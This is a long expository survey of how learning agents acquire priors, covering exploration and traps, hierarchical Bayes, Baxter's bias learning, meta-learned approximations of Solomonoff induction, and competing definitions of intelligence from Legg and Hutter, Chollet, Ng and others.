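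Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis its observations have not ruled out. It would press B almost at once, because under some hypothesis B gives a reward of 1. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed that optimistic agents can be asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues note that this holds only for a restricted set of environments.

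### Where mistakes are fatal

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap where every action yields no reward is therefore optimal. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since there might be something valuable inside.

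In some environments no agent can avoid the risk of permanent loss, for example if the first action irrevocably decides all later reward. Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that has acted badly for a long time can get back most of the value by switching to the best policy, and that the remaining difference shrinks over time. Under this assumption and some conditions on how rewards are discounted, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses per step goes to zero. The assumption is very strong if the planning horizon stays the same length, because the environment must then allow faster and faster recovery.

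Cohen and colleagues show how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense in all computable environments, and its environment never gives it a chance to get nearly maximal reward forever. Then any describable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability.

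The event they mean is the agent's destruction. If the agent is never destroyed, it must have lost every means of destroying itself, which they call incapacitation. An advanced agent in the real world that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities.

Mentee, a proposed agent, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from exploring, and the probability of handing over falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality and does not rule out a fatal mistake earlier on. But the mentor can supply knowledge that the agent could not safely learn alone, such as which buttons not to press.

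### A learning phase or a better prior

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, explained Leike and Hutter's result in a 2015 blog post, and commenters discussed what designers should do about bad priors. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about decision theory, gave the example of an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid" because its prior leads it to expect zero reward for doing anything else. Consistent punishment would eventually make it stop. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray, could keep the agent's expected reward above ε.

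One participant denied that there is a single correct prior and proposed a phase of pure learning, in which an operator forces the agent to try many actions so that it can find out that the threats are empty. If the phase is long enough, all universal priors should lead to the same beliefs. The participant conceded that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long phase, so designers would still need at least a vague notion of a good universal prior.

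This would work in the example with two buttons, where a single forced press of B is enough. Wei Dai asked how the operator could know in general that the agent had explored enough. Suppose its prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. The agent cannot lose this belief during training, because the only direct way to test it is to blow up the sun.

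In a less exotic version of Leike and Hutter's construction, the threatening environment starts to punish departures from A only after a million steps. Any shorter learning phase leaves that environment's weight unchanged, whatever the operator makes the agent do. A longer phase would refute the threat, but another universal prior could postpone the punishment further, so no fixed length is enough for all universal priors.

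Armstrong hoped to establish the minimum amount of exploration an agent needs. The objection was that this amount always depends on the prior. For example, two theories of physics might fit all observations so far, but an experiment to distinguish them would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the theory that predicts destruction is beforehand. Armstrong replied that finding an exploration rate that works with most priors might still be easier than ensuring that agents with those priors explore well, but said this was only an impression.

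Wei Dai argued that an agent with a good prior does not need a learning phase, because it explores as much as it should without an operator. If the prior is bad, forced exploration may leave in place harmful beliefs that later cause a disaster. A learning phase would help only with a prior between these extremes, one that reliably becomes good after a known amount of exploration, and Wei Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior. The participant who had proposed the phase replied that an agent would still need it even with a formula for the right prior. The agent could not work out all the formula's consequences at once, so it would in effect start with a different prior and need time to learn.

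## Priors obtained from earlier data and tasks, 1995–2026

A designer who cannot write down a good prior may still be able to have an agent learn one from earlier tasks, using a method statisticians call hierarchical Bayes. The agent starts with several candidate priors and a probability for each. These probabilities are a prior over priors, or hyper-prior. As the agent works through related tasks, the candidates that predict the data well become more probable. The agent then starts the next task with a better prior and needs less data to learn that task.

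### Coins from one mint

Suppose all of an agent's coins come from one mint, which is either ordinary or a trick mint. An ordinary mint makes fair coins. A trick mint makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. The agent gives each kind of mint a probability of 1/2.

The agent tosses its first coin five times and gets five heads. An ordinary mint's coin does this with probability 1/32, and a trick mint's coin with probability 1/2. The probability of a trick mint therefore rises to 16/17.

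The agent then picks up a second coin. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, as it would without any experience, because a trick mint makes as many two-tailed coins as two-headed ones. But if the coin lands heads, the agent expects heads again with probability 33/34, while an agent without experience would expect it with probability 3/4. Experience with the first coin lets the agent learn faster about the second.

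| First coin's tosses | Probability of a trick mint | Second coin: heads on the first toss | Second coin: heads again after one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| One head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two heads | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Five heads | 16/17 | 1/2 | 33/34 |
| A head and a tail | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, experience has led the agent to the uniform measure. Two tosses are enough here because the hyper-prior gave exactly fair coins a positive weight. Under Carnap's formula, no finite amount of data could lead the agent to that measure.

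The agent would learn nothing about the mint by tossing each of a thousand coins once, because the results would look like tosses of fair coins with either kind of mint. It has to toss at least one coin twice.

The saving can be measured in bits. Suppose the coins come from a trick mint and the agent tosses each one many times. If the agent knew from the start that it was a trick mint, it would lose 1 bit per coin, on the first toss. If it treats each coin as though it came from a separate mint, it loses about 2 bits per coin, or 20 bits over ten coins. If it links the ten coins, it loses about 11 bits, 1 for each coin and 1 for identifying the mint. With n linked coins, it loses about 1 + 1/n bits per coin.

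### Baxter's result

Jonathan Baxter found the same pattern in much larger problems. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000), he considers a learner that faces many tasks from one environment, meaning a probability distribution over tasks. In a face-recognition environment, one task is to recognise Mary and another to recognise Joe.

The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, each a set of candidate rules. It receives training examples from n tasks and chooses the space whose best rule for each task gives the lowest average error on those examples. On a new task, it considers only rules from that space. For handwriting, a good space might contain only rules that ignore small shifts and rotations of a character.

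The number of examples the learner needs per task then grows no faster than

a + b/n

where a is roughly the number it would need if it already knew the right space, and b measures the complexity of the family. In Baxter's main application, the first layers of a neural network compute k features that all tasks share, using W adjustable weights. Each task has its own small set of weights for combining the features. The bound becomes k + W/n, up to constant factors. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, it falls from 10,010 for one task to 110 for a hundred tasks and 11 for ten thousand.

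An upper bound alone does not prove that learning tasks together helps, because learning them separately might need fewer examples than its own upper bound. Baxter therefore also proves a lower bound of the same form for features that take only two values.

Each task needs fewer examples, but the total number of examples still grows as tasks are added. The features are guaranteed to suit new tasks only if the number of training tasks also grows in proportion to W. The guarantee applies to the average across the environment, so the error may still be high on some tasks. If the best available rules have an average error of 1%, up to one task in ten could have an error of 10%.

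Baxter reports a 1998 experiment with Peter Bartlett in which a program trained on 400 Japanese characters to measure how similar characters are. The measure was then used unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

*A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019), which dates from the 1990s, treats the environment's distribution over tasks as an objective prior that the learner can discover by sampling tasks. Engineers usually start a network with a vague prior over its weights, such as a bell curve, under which a typical network does not behave like a face classifier. A learner with this prior may need thousands of pictures to recognise one person, but a few would be enough if it knew the objective prior for faces.

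Let a now be the number of parameters specific to each task and b the number that all tasks share. After m examples of each of n tasks, the expected extra loss on the next example is about

(a + b/n) / 2m

if the learner links the tasks, and (a + b) / 2m if it does not. With a = 10, b = 1,000 and a hundred tasks, linking them cuts the extra loss to a fiftieth. This is still twice the loss of a learner that knew the objective prior. Such a learner gains nothing from linking tasks, just as an agent that knows its mint learns nothing about one coin from another.

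These results assume that the objective prior is among the candidates and that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. If the environment changes, experience can make the agent's predictions worse. Suppose the agent that saw five heads is given a fair coin from another mint without being told. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the agent loses 5.09 bits on the tail, while a newcomer would lose 2.

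### The hyper-prior is also a prior

A prior over priors does not end the regress. The weighted candidates form a Bayesian mixture, a single table of probabilities for sequences of results across all the tasks, like any other prior. For example, if the agent tosses two coins twice each, its probability of four heads is 5/32, compared with 2/32 under the uniform measure. The agent learns everything it knows about mints by conditioning this table.

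Baxter calls the choice of a family of hypothesis spaces the learner's hyper-bias, and describes two extreme cases. The learner has no bias left to learn if the family contains only the ideal space, and cannot acquire one if the family contains only the space of all possible functions, because it has no smaller space to choose.

The berry example from the discussion of the no-free-lunch theorems can illustrate what the hyper-prior contributes. Suppose two agents travel between islands where red, blue and black berries grow. On each island, one of eight functions determines which kinds are edible. On the first island, both agents give each function a probability of 1/8, so knowing whether the red and blue berries are edible doesn't help them predict whether the black ones are.

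One agent treats the islands as unrelated, so it is in the same position on every island. The other assumes that every island's function comes from the same unknown distribution, and regards all distributions over the eight functions as equally likely. Its predictions follow Laplace's rule for eight outcomes. If n_i of the first n islands had function i, the probability that the next island has it too is

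(n_i + 1) / (n + 8)

Suppose all three kinds are edible on the first island. The function "all edible" then has probability 2/9 for the second island, and each of the other seven functions has probability 1/9. If red and blue turn out to be edible there, black is edible with probability 2/3.

The second agent has acquired a bias that its prior for a single island lacked, but only because it assumed from the start that the islands were related. Before testing any berry, it assigns a probability of 1/36 to six edible labels in a row across two islands, while the first agent assigns 1/64. The first agent would find no reason to adopt the second agent's assumption even if it visited a million islands.

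Even the second agent learns only from exact repeats. If red is edible on the second island and blue is not, it learns nothing about black from the first island. With many berries, it would almost never meet the same function twice. To learn from tasks that are similar but not identical, an agent needs a hyper-prior that determines which tasks count as similar, for example those that depend on the same few features.

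Baxter concedes that this may look like replacing one hard choice with another, but argues that the hyper-bias is often much easier to choose. A designer who doesn't know which features distinguish faces may still be confident that a few good ones exist. The designer can then supply a flexible network and learn the features by training it on many faces. This is a good practical answer, because a guess about particular features is more likely to be wrong than a guess that good features exist. A designer could also add a further level and learn the hyper-prior from many environments, but the new top level would again need a prior that links them, so experience can sharpen a bias and extend it to new tasks but cannot create the first one.

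### Evidence that came before the theory

An agent that takes its prior from earlier data must not condition on the same data again. Suppose it follows the rule of succession and sees ten ones, so it assigns probability 11/12 to the next observation being a one. If it takes its posterior as a new prior and conditions on the same ten ones again, that probability rises to 21/22, although it has seen no new data.

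The mistake is easy to avoid when the data are in a file, but harder when a scientist has known the evidence for years before thinking of the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Their standard example is the orbit of Mercury, whose point closest to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it.

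Conditioning on evidence raises a theory's probability only if the theory makes the evidence more probable than the agent already thought it was. If the agent is already certain of Mercury's orbit, conditioning on it does not change the probability of general relativity, even though most physicists regard the orbit as strong evidence for the theory.

One reply is to ask how probable the theory would have seemed to someone who did not know about Mercury. But nobody may ever have held that opinion, and it is unclear how to reconstruct it. It is also unclear where a new theory gets its prior, since the probabilities of the old theories may already add up to 1.

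Hutter claimed in 2007 that the universal prior avoids the problems of old evidence and new theories. The weight it gives a hypothesis H, 2^-K(H), does not depend on whether anyone knows the evidence or has thought of the hypothesis. General relativity therefore had its weight before Einstein was born. To assess it, a scientist starts from that weight and conditions once on all the evidence, old and new.

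Hutter adds that the formula penalises a theory made to fit the evidence by writing the evidence into it. Such a theory's description must be at least about as long as the shortest description of the evidence. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 bits with no pattern. A theory that lists them predicts them perfectly but starts with a weight of about 2^-1000. The uniform measure has a short description and gives the same bits probability 2^-1000, so the two have roughly similar weights after the evidence is seen. A 200-bit theory that correctly predicts 1,000 bits gains a factor of about 2^800 over the uniform measure.

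Hutter treats a subjective prior as the universal prior conditioned on all of a person's past experience, so it is clear where each piece of evidence enters the calculation.

The solution works for an ideal agent whose universal machine was fixed before the evidence arrived. A scientist who picks the machine afterwards can make the penalty disappear by choosing one on which a theory fitted to the evidence has a very short program. Scientists also cannot calculate K(H), so they judge a theory's simplicity by its length in their own mathematical language. People developed that language partly in response to old evidence, so some of the evidence may already have influenced what seems simple.

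### Networks that learn a prior

Engineers now obtain priors from earlier data mostly by training neural networks. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* describes two levels of learning in a network that predicts sequences. During training, the network's weights change as it processes sequences from many tasks. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task by using the part of the sequence it has already processed. Researchers call the whole process meta-learning, or learning to learn.

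The trained weights determine a probability for every sequence, so they act as a prior. Reading the start of a new sequence amounts to conditioning on it. Suppose each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random with probability w. The predictor with the lowest expected logarithmic loss on such data is the Bayesian mixture of all the tasks, weighted by w. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore behave like the mixture, even if nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it.

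Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used this idea to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They designed a universal programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs and trained networks on the outputs. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They tested five network designs in three sizes. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 steps of 128.

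For comparison, they trained the same designs on simpler sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. The exact Bayesian mixture for these sources can be computed, so the best possible predictions were known. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformer, a design that most language models use, matched the exact mixture. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

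No exact answer is available for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with one calculated from the program that generated each sequence, after removing its redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this, although they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The calculated loss is easier to beat than that of Solomonoff's predictor, which would be lower because the predictor also counts every other program with the same output.

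The experiment most relevant to priors tested whether training on random programs helped with other tasks. Transformers trained this way became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The LSTMs transferred best to the simpler sources. Networks can therefore acquire a somewhat general bias from data that contain no human knowledge beyond the design of the programming language.

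Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs seldom resemble the tasks people care about, while the books, code and conversations used to train language models come from people. A language model's prior therefore draws on experience that people had already gathered and organised. Designers can also improve the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they sampled instructions. They prove that such changes can preserve universality in the ideal case, as long as every program keeps a positive probability.

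### Rare tasks in training data

Real networks only approximate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* works out how much prediction error this adds when the network's expected total loss on the training distribution exceeds the mixture's by η bits. The extra error is at most proportional to η when averaged over tasks as they occur in training, but on a single task with weight w it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

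If a task has a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million, the exact mixture would lose at most 20 bits more on it than a predictor that knew the task in advance. With η at only 0.01 bits, the corresponding limit for the network is on the order of 10,000 bits.

The proof constructs a predictor that does this badly. It follows the mixture except after one rare beginning, where it gives probability 1/2 to each possible next bit for 10,000 bits. If that beginning has a probability of one in a million, replacing those predictions adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected training loss. On any task that starts this way, the predictor behaves like the uniform measure for 10,000 bits, yet the problem is barely visible in its average loss.

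A prior learned from data is therefore dependable only for tasks that were common enough in the data. The remedy is to include more of the rare ones. If test tasks are at most C times as frequent as they were in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + C·η. Raising a task's share of the training data from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces the possible error about a thousandfold. But the designer must know which tasks to add, so part of the prior again comes from outside the data.

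### The bias of an untrained network

A network has a bias before it has seen any data, and one artificial neuron is enough to show why. Suppose the neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1. It begins with a starting value, adds a weight for each input that is 1, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Each weight is 1 or −1, and the starting value is ±0.5, ±1.5 or ±2.5, with all 24 combinations equally likely.

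There are sixteen possible functions of two inputs. Eight combinations of the neuron's settings make it always output yes, and eight make it always output no. The other eight combinations each produce a different function, such as "yes if at least one input is 1". The remaining six functions, including "yes if exactly one input is 1", never occur. Equal probabilities for the settings therefore give very unequal probabilities for the functions, just as random input to a universal machine does not produce uniform output.

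Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues that measured this effect in larger networks. They repeatedly gave the weights of a fully connected network random values and recorded how often each function of yes-or-no inputs appeared. Simpler functions were much more common, with probabilities roughly following 2^-K̃, where K̃ measures a function's complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repetition. By this rule, a function with a K̃ 20 bits lower than another's is about a million times as probable. The result hardly changed when they drew the weights from other distributions. In 2024, Goldblum and colleagues had reported a bias toward simplicity in untrained language models.

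Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why large networks generalise well, if real-world patterns tend to be simple too. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, which likewise keeps all hypotheses but gives much more weight to simple ones.

Sterkenburg finds the measurements interesting but objects to treating the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of describing data, and gives higher probability to data with shorter descriptions. A network that resembles Lempel–Ziv compression therefore has only one of many possible simplicity biases. Like every computable learner, it also lacks the universal prior's guarantee. Sterkenburg would rather ask which kinds of data suit this bias.

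This objection does not make the measurements less useful, because they could have turned out otherwise. If a network's random settings had produced all functions equally often, training would have had no preference to build on. But the measurements only show how often functions occur, and whether the frequent functions are also the right ones depends on the data.

A recent theorem connects the two kinds of simplicity more directly. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) studies statistical models with continuous parameters, which can include neural networks. In such a model, many parameter settings may produce the same predictions, so the model can be effectively simpler than its number of parameters suggests. The learning coefficient measures this effective complexity. It is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model and can be much lower in a redundant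 one.

Troiani and Murfet construct one program that approximates Bayesian learning with a given model. The program chooses parameters at random, with more precision as it runs, and prints data generated from them. The probability it assigns to any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under exact Bayesian learning. Solomonoff's predictor includes this program, so the predictor's loss on n independent observations is at most the loss of the best parameters, plus about the learning coefficient times the logarithm of n, plus a constant.

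For a million observations, this extra loss is about 10 million bits for an ordinary model with a million parameters, but about 20,000 bits for a redundant model of the same size with a learning coefficient of 1,000. The theorem helps explain how a large model can still count as simple for Solomonoff's predictor. But it gives only an upper limit on that predictor's loss, and does not prove that a trained network comes close to that limit.

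### How good a prior must be

Learning requires a sufficiently good prior, but nobody has worked out how good it must be for an agent to learn what it needs within, say, a human lifetime. Some speculate that a very general prior would be enough, such as one that weights each hypothesis by the length of its program in Python or another common language. Others suspect that agents need a much more specific prior.

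The amount of data needed might not be the obstacle. Suppose the shortest Python program that predicts everything worth predicting in an agent's surroundings is a billion bits long, or 125 megabytes. An ideal predictor with the Python prior would then lose at most a billion bits more than one that knew the program from the start. A camera that sends a million bits per second delivers a billion bits in 17 minutes, although the bound does not determine when the losses occur.

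Computing time is a much bigger problem. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. A computer that tested 10^18 of them per second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and each additional bit would double the time. A prior that is good enough for an ideal reasoner can therefore be useless for a real one. To learn in feasible time, an agent needs a way to find good hypotheses without searching through all the others.

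Training a network is one way to do most of this learning in advance. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that 64 million sequences were enough for a transformer to match the best possible predictor on one limited class of sources. The same amount of training on random programs produced a small gain on the algorithmic tasks, which suggests that it leaves much to learn outside that class. Neither result establishes a minimum, because the networks' design already gave them a bias, and the experiments did not test how much weaker that bias could have been.

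By contrast, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network that has not been trained on other data. It applies the network to ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and uses it to approximate the best possible compression. The system can rely only on the bias of its design and the examples it is given. Comparing it with a pretrained network on the same puzzles would help show how much of the prior has to come from earlier data, if the comparison also accounts for the computing time each uses.

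## Whether to judge intelligence before or after training, 2007–2026

A network pretrained on many faces can learn to recognise a new face from a few pictures, while the same network with random weights may need thousands. Some researchers have argued that the pretrained network is more intelligent, and others that the two are equally intelligent and differ only in experience.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in human intelligence. Raymond Cattell used "fluid intelligence" for a general, innate ability to deal with new problems, and "crystallised intelligence" for acquired knowledge and skills. Legg and Hutter note that an adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence. Most IQ tests are static: they test what people know and whether they can solve one-off problems, so someone who learns quickly but had little schooling may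 do badly. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, and the score depends on how well the person adapts. Dynamic tests are expensive and more open to examiner bias, but a program can replace the examiner when the subject is a machine.

Given enough time, an agent could solve many problems by trying a vast number of solutions, and Legg and Hutter think this might take little intelligence. Their own measure, universal intelligence, works like a dynamic test because it counts reward from the first cycle and so penalises slow learning.

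### A trained agent as a new policy

This looks like a decision to judge the initial agent, but the formula applies to a trained agent just as well. An agent's policy π gives an action for every history. Let h be the history of its training. After a further history g, the trained agent does what the initial agent would do after h followed by g:

π_h(g) = π(hg)

π_h is a policy in its own right, with its own score, and nothing in the formula marks either one as the real agent.

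Suppose an agent gets two button presses in one of two environments. In the first environment, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. A fresh learner picks its first button at random, then presses it again if it gave a reward and switches if it did not. It is right half the time on the first press and always on the second, so its average reward is 0.75 per press.

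Another agent was trained in the environment where pressing A is rewarded and can no longer revise what it learned. It presses A both times, so it averages 1 there and 0 in the other environment. A third agent had the same training but switches after an unrewarded press, so it averages 1 and 0.5. The table gives each agent's score for different weights on the environment where A is rewarded.

| Agent | Weight 1/5 | Weight 1/2 | Weight 4/5 | Weight 1 |
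|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh learner | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trained where A pays, cannot revise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trained where A pays, revises after a miss | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |

Training can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the weights and on whether the agent can still learn. With equal weights, training lowers the score of the agent that cannot revise by a third and leaves the other agent's score unchanged. The agent that can revise gains from training whenever the environment that rewards A has more than half the weight. The agent that cannot revise gains only if that weight is above three quarters.

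Training can also improve the way an agent learns. An agent that presses at random both times averages 0.5. If it practises in both environments until it learns to repeat a rewarded press and switch after an unrewarded one, its average rises to 0.75, even when the two environments have equal weight.

The averages also depend on the number of presses. Over a hundred presses with equal weights, the fresh learner and the trained agent that can revise both average 0.995, while the agent that cannot revise still averages 0.5. An agent that can revise loses at most one press by not knowing the right button in advance, while one that cannot revise can get all hundred wrong.

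An agent can lose this ability by reasoning correctly. Suppose a Bayesian agent's hypothesis class contains only the two environments. After one reward from button A in training, the agent gives zero weight to the environment where button B gives the reward. If someone then moves the agent there without telling it, it cannot recover. It could recover only if its prior had given positive weight to a hypothesis under which the rewarding button can change.

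### Optimal before and after

Judging an agent before training and judging it after training can be reconciled if the agent maximises expected reward under its prior. Let π be such an agent's policy, and let h be any history with positive probability under π. Suppose that after h, some other policy would earn more on average under the agent's posterior. Then a combined policy could follow π up to h and the other policy afterwards. Its expected total reward at the outset would exceed that of π by the probability of h times the gain, so π would not have been optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays optimal under its posterior throughout training.

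In the example, suppose the agent stays in one environment for three presses, and the first press of A gives a reward. Under the posterior, A is then certain to give a reward, so an agent that presses A twice more gets the highest possible score. If a tester draws a new environment with the original equal weights, an agent that sticks to A averages 0.5, and the fresh learner scores higher. The trained agent does worse because its behavior is optimal under the posterior, while the tester drew the environment from the original weights.

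If the test's weights are updated on the same data as the agent, an optimal agent ranks first whether it is judged before or after training. The timing affects its ranking only if the weights and the agent's knowledge come from different data.

### Weighting the environments an agent is likely to meet

A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, proposes changing how Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments. The measure covers all computable environments, including many that are inconsistent with what people know about the universe. This may suit an agent that plays arbitrary games on a computer. To measure how powerful an agent would be in our universe, the post suggests replacing Solomonoff's prior with its posterior after conditioning on data from our universe.

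If such data showed that A is rewarded in four out of five environments, the tester would use the third column of the table. The trained agent that cannot revise would then score 0.8 and the fresh learner 0.75, reversing their order under equal weights.

One commenter objected that the agent is supposed to learn from these data by itself. With the original prior, an agent earns its score partly by finding out what kind of universe it is in. If the tester uses the posterior instead, the tester has already done this learning, and an agent that starts with the same knowledge has an advantage. As the tester uses more data, the weights concentrate on a few environments, and the score increasingly measures skill in those. In the last column of the table, where only one environment is left, an agent that always presses A gets the maximum score.

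Another commenter pointed to the work of Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, who defines pragmatic general intelligence as an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, "relative to prior distributions over goal and environment space". It is the sum of the agent's success at each goal in each environment, weighted by the probability of that combination. Legg and Hutter's measure is a special case, in which the rewards determine the goal and short programs get the most weight. For a warehouse robot, one could instead give most of the weight to warehouses and to the goal of fetching goods.

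Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. Suppose one agent has a success rate of 0.9 and uses ten units of computing, while another has a rate of 0.8 and uses two. Dividing success by computing gives 0.09 and 0.4, so the second agent now ranks higher.

In Goertzel's definition, the score explicitly depends on weights that someone chooses, just as a universal measure's score depends on the choice of machine. Choosing the weights is useful if a buyer knows where an agent will work. It is less useful for comparing agents made for different places, because each maker can choose weights that favor environments like those its own agent trained in.

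### Judging only what the agent can do

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones, and does not require an intelligent system to learn. Human or automatic judges score the given examples and the system's outputs. If no judge's scores for the two differ by more than a tolerance ε, the system is ε-intelligent with respect to that concept.

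On this view, a language model that consistently answers some kind of problem correctly is intelligent in that domain, even with fixed parameters and deterministic output. The same is true of a simple program that solves calculus problems and of a system that relies on memorised answers. Ng cites pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify microscope images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. After training, they are intelligent with respect to this concept, whatever their general ability to learn.

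A network with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads, so Ng's claim that the model with fixed parameters is clearly incapable of learning is true of its parameters but not necessarily of its behaviour. The trained agent that switches after a miss could be such a network, so a frozen model may correspond to either of the trained agents in the table. Only a test in which the agent has to switch can show which.

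Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026). They reserve the word intelligence for systems that learn from interaction, monitor how well their learning works, and change what they observe or do when it stops working. In their terms, a system that only acts on its predictions has agency. They conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence, although they accept that it often learns as well.

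They support this with tests of a simulated running robot whose policy was frozen. They disturbed the robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. A monitor that tracked how closely the robot's states, actions and outcomes were related detected 89% of the disturbances, while one that tracked only rewards detected 44%. The reward monitor's median detection delay was also about four times as long.

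This is good evidence that a frozen agent's rewards can hide a problem, at least for a while. Whether the agent is intelligent still depends on how intelligence is defined. Someone who needs a translation can reasonably accept Ng's standard and ignore how the translator learned, but anyone who wants to use a system in changing conditions also needs to know what it does when its training no longer fits.

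### Chollet's measure of efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued instead that intelligence lies in how a system gets from its initial state to its trained one. He observed that developers can reach any level of skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, and that the skill is then little evidence of the system's own ability to generalise.

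Chess is the standard example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to acquire the skill. The same inference fails for a chess program, because the programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet calls the program an artifact of their intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

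Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. For general intelligence, he proposes a formula. In simplified notation, the system's score on a task T is

v(T) · Σ_C Pr(C) · difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks in a chosen range. C stands for a possible course of training and Pr(C) for its probability. The factor v(T) is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at the task.

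The other three quantities refer to the shortest program that reaches this level of skill:

- Built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, is the share of this program's information that the system contains at the start.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training, divided by the length of the program. At each step, only information that the system does not already have counts.
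- Difficulty is the share of the program's information that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If fitting the examples is enough to solve the task, the difficulty is zero.

A system therefore scores well if it starts with little relevant knowledge, receives little more, and still becomes skilled at tasks that differ substantially from its training examples. A system that memorises the examples scores nothing when the difficulty is zero, however well it performs.

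Suppose the shortest program for a task has 1,000 bits, and two systems each start with 100 of them. One retains everything it sees, so it needs 900 bits of experience. The other retains a missing bit only after seeing it three times. Each repetition counts again because the system still lacks that bit, so it needs 2,700 bits.

| System | Built-in knowledge + experience, counted from the beginning | The same sum, counted from halfway through training |
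|---|---|---|
| Retains everything | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.0 |
| Needs each bit three times | 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8 | 0.55 + 1.35 = 1.9 |

In the last column, the count begins when each system has retained half of the bits it lacked, and what it learned before that point counts as built-in knowledge. The efficient system's sum is the same whenever the count begins, but a later start leaves out part of the other system's waste. The choice between judging the initial agent and the trained agent therefore matters less under Chollet's formula, but it still matters, because a developer can make an inefficient learner look better by starting the count late.

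Chollet tries to limit this by distinguishing what is new to the system from what is also new to its developer. A developer may have prepared a system for a situation that the system has never encountered. A test of general ability should therefore use tasks that neither has seen.

The formula depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet instead designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what humans have from birth. If every test-taker has this knowledge, differences in built-in knowledge should matter less.

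### Children, adults and crossing curves

Ng treats efficiency and skill as separate dimensions, so a system can be highly intelligent and still learn slowly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) objects more strongly to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Chen compares six definitions by criteria that Carnap proposed for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. One criterion is that the new concept must resemble the old one. Chen argues that learning efficiency fails this criterion because studies find that children learn better than adults, which would mean that human intelligence declines with age. Chen adds that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly, and would therefore rank far above humans.

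The example of children is an objection to a definition based on speed alone, but Chollet's formula also credits a system for handling tasks unlike its examples. It counts relevant information rather than time, so a fast memoriser need not score highly. Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing, which also does not fit the formula, since the formula lowers a system's score for using more data. Still, most people would hesitate to call a child more intelligent than the adult it becomes, which suggests that the everyday word covers both fluid and crystallised intelligence.

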